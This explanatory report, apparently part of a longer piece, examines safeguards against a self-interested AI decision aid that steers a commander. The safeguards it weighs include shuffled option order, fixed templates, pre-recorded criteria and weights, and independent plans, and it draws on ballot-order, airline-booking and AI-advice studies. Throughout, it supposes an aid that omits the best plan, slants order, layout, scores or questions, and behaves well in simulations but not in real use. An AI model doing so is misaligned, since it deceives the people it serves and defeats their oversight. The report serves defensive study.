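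But this check needs many trials, scored by what the decision maker wants. The researchers collected 400 games for each value of *ε*, and a headquarters can't repeat a real battle that many times. It could run simulations instead, but a self-interested aid might rank plans well in the simulations, get a low *ε*, and then leave out plan A in a real battle.

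## Does random or neutral ordering remove the steering?

Shuffling the options is one of the easiest safeguards to apply, because software can do it instantly. If that software is outside the aid's control, the aid can no longer choose which option appears first. Elections offer the best evidence on how much order matters, because some states decide the order of candidates by lot and then publish the votes.

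### California's alphabet lottery

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide races. The state's supreme court struck down that rule, along with alphabetical order, and the legislature replaced them with a lottery. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) describes the procedure. Officials seal each letter of the alphabet in an identical opaque capsule, shake the capsules in a container and draw them one by one. They then sort surnames using the drawn order as the alphabet, so Campbell comes before Carlson if M is drawn before R.

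For statewide offices, California adds rotation, which gives each candidate each position about equally often. The first of the state's 80 assembly districts uses the order from the lottery. In each later district, the candidate at the top moves to the bottom and everyone else moves up one place. In a race with four candidates, each one is listed first in 20 districts.

Suppose 49% of voters prefer Ames and 51% prefer Baker, and being listed first on the ballot adds four points to a candidate's share. If the order rotates by district, Ames gets 53% in half the districts and 45% in the other half. If the districts are alike, Ames averages 49% and Baker wins, as most voters prefer. If every ballot lists Ames first, Ames wins with 53%.

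Ho and Imai studied 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. They compared each candidate's vote share in the districts that listed the candidate first on the ballot with their share elsewhere.

| Candidates | Gain from first place, general elections | Gain from first place, primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 points | 1.89 points |
| Republicans | −0.06 points | 2.16 points |
| Minor parties (range of party averages) | 0.16 to 0.56 points | 0.40 to 6.59 points |
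| Nonpartisan | 1.95 points | 3.44 points |

In general elections, the estimated effect of being listed first is indistinguishable from zero for the two major parties. Ho and Imai argue that considering each further candidate takes effort, so some voters stop at the first acceptable name. Party labels save voters that effort in a general election, but in a primary all the candidates have the same label. The effect tended to grow with the number of candidates. In 7 of 59 primaries, being listed first might have gained the runner-up more votes than the margin of victory.

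An earlier analysis found a much larger effect, estimating that George W. Bush's vote share in California in 2000 was 9.5 points higher where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai point out that the lottery happens only once per election, and the candidate order then rotates from district to district in a fixed sequence. By chance, the districts that listed Bush near the top also had more registered Republicans. When they compared first place with all other positions, the estimate fell to about one point and was not statistically significant. Rotation equalises the number of districts where each candidate is listed first, but those districts may still differ.

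*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) examines 29,076 elections for city, county, school and other local offices in California between 1995 and 2021. In these races, candidates are listed by an alphabet drawn by lottery, and the order is the same on every ballot, without rotation. Being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points and the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points. The effect was larger for low-profile offices such as treasurer or school board member, and not statistically significant for prominent ones such as mayor.

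The local lottery gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first. After the draw, one candidate has the whole advantage of that position until voting ends.

### Lists that people hear or rank

The first option does not always have the advantage. Survey researchers have found that people who read a list of answers tend to favour the early ones, while people who hear it often favour the last ones. The usual explanation is that readers can stop at the first acceptable answer, whereas listeners have little time to consider the early answers and remember the last ones best. On ballots, which voters read, Ho and Imai found little sign of an advantage for candidates in the middle or at the end. If the survey findings also hold for military briefings, a plan might gain from being first on a slide but last in a talk.

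Asking people to rank all the options creates another problem. In *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, Atsusaka (2024) ran survey experiments before the 2022 elections in Alaska and Oakland, showing 354 and 258 respondents the candidates in random order. A candidate's position on the list had little consistent effect on how people ranked that candidate.

But some respondents seemed to fill in the grid to make a geometric pattern. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so with random order and sincere answers, each pattern should appear about 4% of the time. Some were much more common, especially the straight diagonal, which ranks the candidates in the order listed. Each respondent also ranked the same candidates twice, in separate questions. For the two Alaskan races, 31% and 37% of respondents produced the same pattern both times, although at most 3% had seen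 the candidates in the same order.

Atsusaka also compared districts in Alaska's real 2022 Senate election, where the order of candidates rotated. About 0.6% to 3% of ballots that ranked all four candidates may have just followed the printed order. Randomisation spreads such ballots among the candidates, but it can't recover what those voters would have preferred. A staff officer who ranks six plans in a hurry might also follow the listed order, and shuffling the plans would not make that ranking more informative.

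### One commander, one list

Like a local electorate that sees only one ballot order, a commander making a single decision sees the options in only one order. In the earlier example, two plans are worth 90 and 88, and the commander overrates whichever is listed first by five points. A self-interested aid that favours the weaker plan will list it first. The commander then rates it 93 against 90, picks it and loses 2 points. If a coin toss decides the order, this happens half the time, so the average loss is 1 point.

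Shuffling therefore removes the aid's control over the order effect but leaves the effect in place. The commander still makes the wrong choice in half of these cases, and chance now determines which half.

Shuffling can do harm when the aid is honest. Suppose an imperfect aid ranks plans by merit and puts the better of two close plans first 80% of the time. The first-place bonus then usually goes to the better plan, and the commander loses 0.4 points on average. Shuffling would raise the average loss to 1 point because it discards the information in the aid's ranking. The harm is limited, since order only settles close calls, but it means shuffling is most useful when there is reason to suspect the aid's aims.

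A neutral rule, such as listing plans by start time or cost, also stops the aid from choosing the order directly. But unlike a lottery, the rule is predictable, so the aid can adjust a plan to move it up the list. If the order is alphabetical, an aid that names the plans can give the plan it promotes a name beginning with A. If the earliest start comes first, the aid can make that plan start an hour earlier.

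### Showing the same options in different orders

The better fix is to have several people judge the same plans in different orders. In the example above, one officer sees the weaker plan first and gives it 93 and the better plan 90. Another sees the better plan first and gives it 95 and the weaker plan 88. Their votes would tie, but averaging their scores puts the better plan ahead by 92.5 to 90.5, which restores the true gap of 2 points. The commander can also learn from a tied vote that the choice is close enough for order to decide it.

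With plans B, C and D, three orders (BCD, CDB and DBC) are enough to put each plan in each position once. But C comes directly after B in two of these orders and never directly after D. If a plan looks better when it follows a poor one, the staff would need all six orders to balance this effect. The officers also have to score the plans separately before they discuss them, or the first to speak may influence the rest.

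Averaging cancels the first-place bonus exactly only if being first helps every option by the same amount. In Freeder and colleagues' data, the benefit varied among non-incumbents, with first place worth 1.9 points to non-white candidates and 1.2 points to white candidates. Freeder and colleagues suggest that extra visibility helps most when voters would otherwise overlook a candidate. An unfamiliar plan might likewise gain more from first place than a standard one, and averaging would leave part of that difference in the scores.

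AI models can act as the reviewers. Unlike people, they can read the plans in each order with no memory of the previous reading. They need to repeat the review this way because order affects their choices too. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested AI agents that choose products for shoppers. In each trial, the agent recommended one of two products with matching specifications and customer ratings. Usually one product also had a marketing claim, or cue, such as "Only a few left in stock."

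GPT-4o, the model used in most tests, picked the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The researchers balanced the positions, so a model with no preference for either would have picked the first product in 50% of trials. The rate rose to about 65% when the cue had little influence on GPT-4o's choice. Jev, which outputs choice probabilities instead of text, picked the first product in 60.1% of trials, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97%.

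Buecheler and colleagues also measured the first-place bonus in terms of price, by removing the cues and raising the price of one product until the model stopped favouring it. For the models most sensitive to price, being first offset a price increase of at most 3.2%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o mini. As with voters, order mattered most when little else separated the options. These were choices between two consumer products, mostly by models that newer ones have surpassed, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would judge military plans. They are still a reason for a headquarters to test its own model before trusting it to compare options.

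Averaging over orders can also hide a model's preference for a position. A model that always picks the first option will pick each of two plans half the time when the order alternates, so it will seem to find them equally good. Checking the results for each order separately will show that the model has not compared the plans. More runs would not help, and the staff should leave that model out of the average.

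### New Jersey's county line

Drawing positions by lot does little to prevent steering if someone can still decide who enters the draw or how the page is laid out. For decades, 19 of New Jersey's 21 counties grouped candidates on primary ballots by slogan instead of by office. Each county party let only its endorsed candidates use its slogan, so they appeared together in one column or row, known as the county line.

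These ballots did involve a draw. According to the plaintiffs in *Kim v. Hanlon*, as summarised by the federal judge (Quraishi, 2024), candidates who joined a group moved with it to whatever column the draw gave its leading candidate. The plaintiffs said candidates who ran alone could not get the first position and could end up several columns away from their opponents, in a part of the page people called "Ballot Siberia".

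The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Kim v. Hanlon* (2024) reports that Josh Pasek, a political scientist and expert witness, found that voters chose endorsed candidates for Congress 11.6% more often on a county line than on a ballot organised by office. Another expert witness, Julia Sass Rubin, a public policy professor at Rutgers University, found an average benefit of 12%. The effect Pasek found was far larger when no incumbent was running and the candidates were not well known, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A revamped ballot design jumpstarts democracy in New Jersey* (2024).

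Rubin had earlier found a gap of 38 percentage points. Knapp (2026) explains in *New Jersey's old ballot system reaches the end of the line* that this figure came from 45 candidates for Congress who had the line in some counties while an opponent had it in others. It included the effect of everything else that comes with a party's endorsement, while the later estimate of about 12 points was for the ballot design alone.

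Even 12 points is about six times what major-party candidates gained from being listed first in California's primaries. The ratio is rough because the methods and states differ, but it suggests that grouping and layout can steer people much more than order does. The design also confused voters. The appeals court cites a 2020 Democratic primary in which almost a third of one county's voters cast invalid votes by picking more than one candidate for the same office.

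In March 2024, Quraishi ordered clerks to stop using the county line in that year's Democratic primary, and the appeals court upheld the order in April. The replacement ballots listed candidates by office, in an order set by a draw. Gothamist's *It's hard to tell the 'county line' is gone* (2024) reported that endorsed candidates in Essex County still had the top places in several major races, which appeared side by side. A fair draw can produce that result by chance. Rubin proposed having a computer randomise the order separately for each voting district, which would share the top places more evenly among candidates.

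In March 2025, New Jersey lawmakers required ballots to be organised by office. The State of New Jersey's *Primary Election Ballot Design Guide* (2025) tells clerks not to set any candidate apart with a different font, size or alignment. New Jersey Policy Perspective's *New Law Preserves Anti-Democratic Ballot Design* (2025) objects that the law still groups candidates who share a slogan. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2025) reports that a federal judge warned in June 2025 that parts of the law might be unconstitutional. According to Knapp, Quraishi found in May 2026 that clerks could still arrange ballots to favour some candidates.

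Bergen County, the last to hold out, settled in August 2026. It must now hold a separate draw for each office and can't use the draw for one race to place a whole group of endorsed candidates. Suppose the party's slate and a rival slate each have one candidate for each of five offices. If a single draw places the whole slate, the party's slate takes all five top places half the time. With five separate draws, it does so one time in 32. Every candidate has an even chance of being first under both methods, so checking each candidate's odds separately would reveal nothing wrong with the single draw.

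A headquarters that shuffles its plans would need similar rules for page layout. If the aid still does the layout, it can give the large map and the full-page timeline to the plan it is steering towards, and put two rival plans together in one column. A fixed template, with the same headings and space for every plan, would prevent much of this. It would not control what the aid writes under the headings, which mattered far more than placement in the e-book experiment.

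### Airline booking screens

In the early 1980s, most travel agents booked flights through computer systems that airlines owned. United's Apollo and American's Sabre handled about 70% of the domestic revenue that agents booked. According to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, these systems listed their owners' flights first, which led agents to book more passengers on them. After complaints from other airlines and an investigation, federal rules requiring unbiased displays took effect in November 1984.

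The airlines then disagreed about how much steering was left. A 1983 analysis for United had estimated that the airline's revenue rose by 13% when a travel agency used Apollo instead of a competitor's system. United argued that the extra revenue from Apollo ended with the new rules. Consultants working for 11 rival airlines assumed that half of it remained. GAO found that both sides had arbitrarily adjusted figures from before the rules.

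GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992) reports general agreement that bias in the order of flights had virtually disappeared. Yet the Department of Transportation had found in 1988 that the airlines that owned the systems still earned at least 9% more airline revenue than they would have without them. The department did not know exactly why, but it suspected the design of the systems.

GAO describes several differences in how the systems treated their owners and other airlines:

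- Agents sometimes needed more keystrokes to get the latest seat information for other airlines, or had to telephone them.
- If an agent did not specify an airline, some functions showed the owner's information by default.
- The owner's seat assignments came through instantly, while other airlines' could take minutes or hours.

A travel agent with a customer waiting had reason to prefer the flight that was quicker to book, wherever it appeared on the screen. An AI aid could steer a commander in the same way by producing a finished order for plan C in seconds but asking for more data before completing plan B.

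Some of these differences did not require intent to steer. The owner's internal reservation system often ran on the same computers as the booking system, while other airlines had to connect from outside. Rivals also withheld some data, such as frequent-flyer records, to keep it from the owner. The operators of the two largest booking systems said the differences had little effect on bookings, but still planned to remove some of the defaults. GAO recommended that the government require them to fix every difference they could without separating the internal systems from the booking systems.

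Neutral ordering also left room for omission. GAO's 1986 report lists limits on the number of connecting flights shown on screen as one possible remaining source of bias. It also says the systems' owners might load other airlines' fares and schedules incorrectly, but it treats this only as a potential violation and gives no confirmed case. The report therefore does not substantiate stories that owners suppressed rivals' cheap fares. The US government ended the rules in 2004, after American carriers had sold their stakes in the systems.

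### Options that no order includes

Both reforms depended on people who knew they had lost out. Rival airlines could see their flights listed below those of the system's owner, and New Jersey's candidates could see their names in a far column of the ballot. They complained, paid for studies and, in New Jersey, went to court. When an aid leaves out plan A, there may be nobody who both knows that A exists and has a reason to object.

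Reordering cannot restore a plan that the aid left out. If the aid omits plan A and lists only C and D, a careful staff can show the two plans in both orders, use an identical template for each and average the scores of several officers, and the officers will agree on C. Because their agreement no longer depends on the order, the commander may trust the choice more than before, even though nobody has considered A.

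## Does it help to fix criteria and weights before any options appear?

A commander who sees the list of plans before deciding what matters may judge them by a standard taken from the list. If the aid's favoured plan is fast and its description emphasises speed, the commander can start to see speed as the point of the operation. One defence is for the commander to write down the criteria and their weights before seeing any plans.

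Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, calls this value-focused thinking. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, he contrasts it with the usual habit of finding alternatives first and only then considering how to evaluate them. He explains in JPT that people with that habit bring in their values only implicitly, when they think about the pros and cons of options they already have. He gives the example of air pollution standards, whose drafters have usually compared pollutant concentrations. Asking the people affected what they care about would also bring up health, visibility and jobs. Keeney's main argument for the method is that it leads people to better alternatives, but it could also protect them from a slanted list of options.

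### Setting and recording the weights

A common way to compare plans is to score each one on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the results. The weights add up to 1.

Swing weighting is one way to set the weights. The decision maker first describes the worst and best realistic results on each criterion, such as 60 and 5 casualties for safety, or 72 and 12 hours for speed. They then imagine a plan with the worst result on every criterion and choose the criterion they would most like to raise from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it. If safety gets 100, speed 60 and reversibility (how easily the commander can call the plan off) 40, dividing each by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

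Asking the commander only how important speed is would leave out how much the feasible plans differ in speed. If they all took between 12 and 14 hours, speed should have little weight, however much the commander values it in general.

US Army planning doctrine has staffs develop evaluation criteria during mission analysis, before they develop courses of action. To make this a safeguard, the staff would also record each criterion's definition, range and weight, with a timestamp, where the aid can't alter the record. Whether the aid should see the record is less clear. It needs the criteria to search for good plans, but an aid that is steering the decision can use the weights to work out which lists would get its favoured plan chosen. A compromise is to give the aid the criteria but withhold the weights, which would make its search somewhat worse.

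### A worked example

Suppose an aid presents two plans, P and Q, with scores out of 10:

| Plan | Safety (0.5) | Speed (0.3) | Reversibility (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Q | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.2 |

P wins narrowly. If the commander reads a stirring account of Q's speed and moves 0.1 of the weight from safety to speed, P's total falls to 6.0 and Q's rises to 6.6. A shift of 0.025 would have produced a tie. Nobody can state their priorities that precisely, so the commander could easily make such a change without noticing, but a written record of the original weights makes it visible.

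But the record does not constrain the scores. With the original weights, raising Q's safety score from 5 to 6 brings Q's overall score to 6.7, and Q wins. Fixed weights therefore do not protect a decision maker whose aid supplies the scores, and a comparison table requested from a chatbot has the same weakness. Someone other than the aid has to assign the scores, or at least check those that could change the winner.

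People can corrupt scores too, and a criterion fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that US commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. The units doing the counting exaggerated the figures to please their superiors. The count also did not capture the enemy's determination, and in a later survey only 2% of American commanders considered it an effective measure.

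The ranges also have to be fixed in advance. Some scoring methods rescale each criterion so that the worst plan on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only P and Q on the list, P then wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Suppose the aid adds a throwaway plan that scores 0 on safety, 4 on speed and 0 on reversibility. Q is no longer the worst plan on safety or reversibility, so its rescaled scores on both rise and it wins by 0.78 to 0.7, although neither the weights nor the original scores have changed. Ranges that the commander set beforehand would prevent this.

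Recorded criteria can also give some warning that a good option was left out, if they include a minimum score. Suppose the commander in the four-plan example had written down a minimum of 80. If the list contained only C and D, worth 55 and 40, neither would qualify, and the commander would ask for more plans. However, a commander who can't think of A has little basis for setting the minimum at 80 instead of 50, and an aid that supplies the scores could inflate C's.

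### Do people shift their criteria?

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) tested whether evaluators redefine merit to fit a candidate they favour. Participants judged applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others well educated. They rated men's and women's qualities similarly but treated whichever strengths the male applicant had as more important for the job. In a further experiment, participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

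Evaluators also shifted their criteria in a 2008 experiment by Phelan, Moss-Racusin and Rudman, which Athena's Angels summarises in *Shifting criteria for hiring*. They gave less weight to competence and more to interpersonal skills when women applying for leadership roles came across as competent and ambitious.

Uhlmann and Cohen's samples were small, and their main result did not replicate. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, a team that included Uhlmann, reran the police chief experiment with many more participants in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). This time, male evaluators favoured the women. Participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the female candidate, the reverse of the original pattern. Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and tried not to look sexist. The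 replication did not repeat the commitment experiment, so it is not direct evidence for or against that result.

Better evidence on commitment comes from a large experiment by Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants read about studies that compared home care with day care for children, either by assigning children at random or by matching similar children statistically. Participants who had made no commitment rejected the method of a study whose results contradicted their beliefs. Those who first stated which method they considered more valid did not show this bias.

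The bias was no weaker among people whose children were already in home care or day care than among those who only expected to have children, which suggests that a personal stake does not remove it. But the bias followed what participants already believed, not what they hoped was true, so the experiment can't show whether committing to criteria in advance would restrain a commander who badly wants a particular plan to be right. Nobody tried to talk participants out of their criteria either, as a decision aid might.

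### Criteria that people forget

Fixing criteria and weights in advance helps only if people know what they want. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), business students listed every objective that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked those they had already named.

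| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Named unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Degree programme, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The figures are averages per person. Participants often missed objectives that mattered to them. In the two degree experiments, 71% and 79% of participants missed at least one of their own top five objectives. The internship students were making a real decision at the time and had a week to think, yet still missed about half of their objectives. They rated the missed ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for those they had named.

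Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that the master list led people to tick objectives they didn't really have, since participants answered anonymously and rated the objectives they had missed as important. To check that the internship students were paying attention, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned to the rating sheets. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students were not endorsing everything they saw. The experiments did not test whether missing objectives led to worse decisions.

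Experienced managers also left out many objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of a new software company that the disk-drive maker Seagate was assembling. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half.

A commander who fixes the criteria too early may also lock in their omissions. If the criteria don't include keeping the road to the hospital open, a plan that blocks the road loses no points. A self-interested aid that can read the criteria could even search for plans that score well but cause harm the criteria don't measure.

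The same researchers then looked for ways to help people remember their objectives (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*). In one experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. Those who were only asked to review their lists added 0.55 on average. Others first read that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives, and that the missed ones matter just as much. They added 2.77, or 4.87 if also asked for at least nine more. The additions were about as important to them as the original objectives.

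Giving examples did not help. In another experiment, some participants saw four sample objectives for choosing a degree programme, including the school's ranking and reputation. After an adjustment for those four, they listed no more objectives than people who saw no examples, and they later recognised more that they had missed (10.8 against 7.9). The examples may have anchored their thinking, so an aid that suggests a few starting criteria could narrow a commander's thinking even if the suggestions are sensible.

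Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own lists first, try to double their length, and only then consult a template or talk to the group. A headquarters could have the commander and several officers do this separately, pool the results and compare them with a template written in peacetime. In the first of the degree experiments, the whole procedure took about 15 minutes. That is too long for a missile warning, but the staff can do most of it in advance for kinds of decisions that recur.

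### Who asks the questions?

If people need prompting, the aid could interview them about their priorities. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested how much an aid could steer just by choosing what to ask. In each case, a simulated shopper with fixed preferences had two products to choose from. An AI model asked the shopper one question about which of two features mattered more, and the shopper answered truthfully. A fresh instance of the same model, given no information about sponsorship, then used the question and answer to recommend a product.

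The questioner received one of three instructions. Under the neutral one, it was to ask about a useful trade-off. A mild commercial version added that the platform benefited from one product, but that the questioner should remain helpful. Under the targeted version, it was to ask about the sponsored product's strongest feature and leave out its rival's. Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time under both the neutral and mild instructions, and 70% under the targeted one. Compared with neutral questions, targeted ones left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

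The method also works on the two plans above. An aid steering towards Q could ask the commander, "Which matters more, speed or reversibility?" Given weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the commander would truthfully answer speed. A recommender that knows only this answer will favour Q, the much faster plan, because the question left out safety.

Checking the recommendation against the conversation is therefore not enough, and reviewing the questions put to the shopper can catch problems that this check misses. Li had an AI judge review 20 of the targeted cases, and it found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that were substantially worse for the shopper than the best choice. When the same judge assessed whether the question had covered the real trade-off, it flagged all 20 cases.

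The experiment involved no human subjects, and real shoppers might volunteer what the question left out. The cases were variations on one simple template, and the only instruction that did harm explicitly told the model to hide the rival's strength. The mild instruction had no detectable effect, which is some reassurance about ordinary commercial incentives. But the targeted questions also misled a simple statistical recommender, so a better recommender would not necessarily solve the problem. It is safer to keep the aid out of the elicitation. A staff officer can ask the questions, or the commander can fill in a fixed questionnaire that covers every criterion and every pair of criteria in the same way each time.

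### When the options change the goals

One objection to fixing criteria first is that people partly discover their goals by looking at options. A commander may not realise how much the hospital road matters until they see a plan that would block it. The students' experience supports this, since a list of possibilities reminded them of objectives they had missed after a week of thought. Keeney considers it useful to go back and forth between values and alternatives, provided values come first.

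Fixed criteria can allow for this if the commander logs each revision with the old and new weights, the reason, and the plan that prompted it. The staff can then total the scores under both sets of weights, which takes a minute or two once the scores are in a spreadsheet. If the winner stays the same, the revision needs no further discussion. If the winner changes, the commander should ask whether the reason would still hold if it favoured the other plan. Over many decisions, the log could also show whether revisions keep favouring the kind of plan that the aid promotes.

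A log of revisions doesn't show whether the commander discovered something or was persuaded by the aid, because a capable aid can supply a good reason for almost any revision. A second officer who has not talked to the aid is better placed to judge the reason. A new criterion should also prompt a new search, because the aid may have discarded plans that do well on it. If the commander only rescores P and Q, the plan that keeps the hospital road open may never appear.

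## Does it help to think up options before seeing the machine's?

Fixed criteria can expose a poor list, but someone still has to think of a better plan. An independent option is one that the commander or staff produce without the aid and before they see its list. It can be useful even if it is far from the best plan available, because it limits how much damage a bad list can do.

### A floor under the choice

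In the four-plan example, the aid lists only C and D, and the commander picks C, worth 55, instead of A, worth 90. Suppose the commander has already written down a plan of their own, worth 60 to them and 20 to the aid. The commander picks it because it is worth more to them than C or D, and ends up 30 points short of A instead of 35. The aid's score drops from 100 to 20.

An aid that predicts such a plan will list B, which is worth 70 to the commander and 60 to the aid. The commander then picks B and loses 20 points. The commander's own plan cuts the loss by 15 points even though nobody carries it out.

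If the commander's own plan is worth *h*, they never have to settle for less than *h*, so the loss is at most 90 − *h*. The floor is only as high as the plan is good:

| Worth of the commander's own plan | Aid does not expect it | Aid expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Picks C, loses 35 | Picks C, loses 35 |
| 60 | Picks own plan, loses 30 | Picks B, loses 20 |
| 75 | Picks own plan, loses 15 | Picks own plan, loses 15 |

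In the last row, only A could beat the commander's plan. The aid values A at 10 and the commander's plan at 20, so it still leaves A out.

The floor holds only if the commander compares the plans accurately. If the commander's own plan is worth 60, the aid can get C chosen again by distorting the comparison by more than five points, perhaps by exaggerating a risk in the commander's plan. This is another reason to have someone other than the aid score the plans. Commanders may also overrate their own ideas. If the plan were worth 40 but the commander scored it at 60, they would choose it over C and lose 50 points, more than they would have lost without a plan of their own.

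### Fixation

Fixation is the tendency to produce variants of examples one has already seen. An officer who reads about C and D and then tries to think of something different may just come up with C at a later start time. The staff should therefore write down their ideas before opening the aid's list.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, describe an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers could see AI-generated plot ideas. Readers rated their stories as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to each other, by 10.7% among writers offered one idea and 8.9% among those offered five. Wan and Kalman suspected that the ideas were too alike because they all came from the same prompt. When they used plots from ten AI personas with different backgrounds and tastes, the stories stayed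 as varied as those of unaided writers. Varied examples may therefore do less harm, but a self-interested aid can choose examples that are all alike.

Even limited early use of AI can narrow people's thinking. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, a 2026 experiment on document-based writing, found that using a language model only to get oriented anchored which documents, ideas and positions people later pursued.

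### Who leads the idea work?

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) tested what happens when people write an idea alone and then develop it with AI. They asked 486 people in Britain for new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. In one group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote each participant's idea. In another, it suggested alternatives and improvements. In a third group, which used a "question mode", it offered facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields, then asked questions that helped participants develop the idea they had chosen. A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth used no AI.

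The researchers measured diversity as each idea's distance in meaning from the average of its group's initial ideas. Diversity fell by 0.09 when the model rewrote the ideas and by 0.03 when it made suggestions, but rose by 0.07 in question mode. These changes are fairly large, since the groups' final ideas averaged between 0.31 and 0.38 on a closely related measure. In a sample of 20 conversations per group, 90% of the people whose ideas the model rewrote simply accepted the new version.

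Greater diversity came with lower ratings. Experts from a car manufacturer gave the rewritten ideas an average rating of 3.11, compared with 2.96 for ideas from question mode and 2.68 for those produced without AI. Participants also reported more mental effort in question mode (60 out of 100) than in the rewriting group (41).

A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, had less clear results. Ideas from question mode were again more diverse than ideas the model had rewritten in one step, but not significantly more diverse than ideas the model had led people through in several steps. Suggestions no longer narrowed the range of ideas. How much the aid narrows people's ideas seems to depend on the task as well as on who leads.

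The participants whose ideas the model rewrote had each started with their own idea, and the results still converged. Writing first is therefore not enough if the aid can then revise what people wrote. A headquarters should keep the original plan on the list beside any revised version. Otherwise a self-interested aid could "improve" the commander's plan until it was much the same as C.

### Committing to an answer first

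Several experiments have tested whether people rely less on AI if they must answer before seeing its advice. Most involve a set question, such as what illness a patient has, so they are only indirect evidence about thinking up plans.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, participants who faced one of these hurdles followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the advice immediately. They were correct 27% of the time instead of 8%, but participants with no AI were correct 49% of the time. Across all questions, the hurdles did not significantly change accuracy.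 The three hurdles also did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit may come from any delay rather than from answering first.

Experts respond in a similar way. *Who Goes First?* (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI that flagged possible problems. Those who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged problems, while those who first made a provisional diagnosis reported 65%. Overall accuracy was about the same (91% and 90%), because the second group followed the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Making a provisional diagnosis added no measurable time. After seeing the flags, the second group revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed.

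Answering first can also lead to worse answers when the AI is good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors. They scored 75% on diagnostic cases without AI, 82% if they answered before consulting a customised GPT-4, and 85% if they consulted it from the start. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who consulted the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. They also took an average of 631 seconds per case, against 688 for those who answered first, although this difference was not significant in the main analysis.

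The requirement does not always reduce reliance either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three similar interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

Thinking up options first protects people largely because they are reluctant to abandon a first answer, which may itself be wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, people rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but accepted correct advice only 34% of the time. The reluctance that helps people resist steering therefore also leads them to reject good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their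 evidence and their confidence before seeing AI output, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong estimate.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI answer separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. When they combined existing judgments this way, accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people received AI advice. The method needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, because the cases that misled the AI often misled the tiebreaker too. The overall gain depended on the AI being right 77% of the time, so it is a poor guide to what would happen with a self-interested AI when the stakes are high.

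Time pressure weakens the case for thinking up options first. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* found that access to the model from the start helped people who were short of time but could harm those who had time to deliberate. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a study in which, under time pressure, people who saw AI advice before making an initial decision were faster and about as accurate. Writing a plan also takes longer than naming a diagnosis, so the small delays in the medical experiments probably understate the delay for a headquarters.

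### When to show the aid your plan

The commander should not show their plan to the aid too early. In their trial, Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where it had those answers, its list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not seen them, its list included all three of the diagnoses doctors had given for the same case only 3% of the time. If an aid copies the commander's idea onto its list, finding the idea there is no longer evidence that the aid searched widely.

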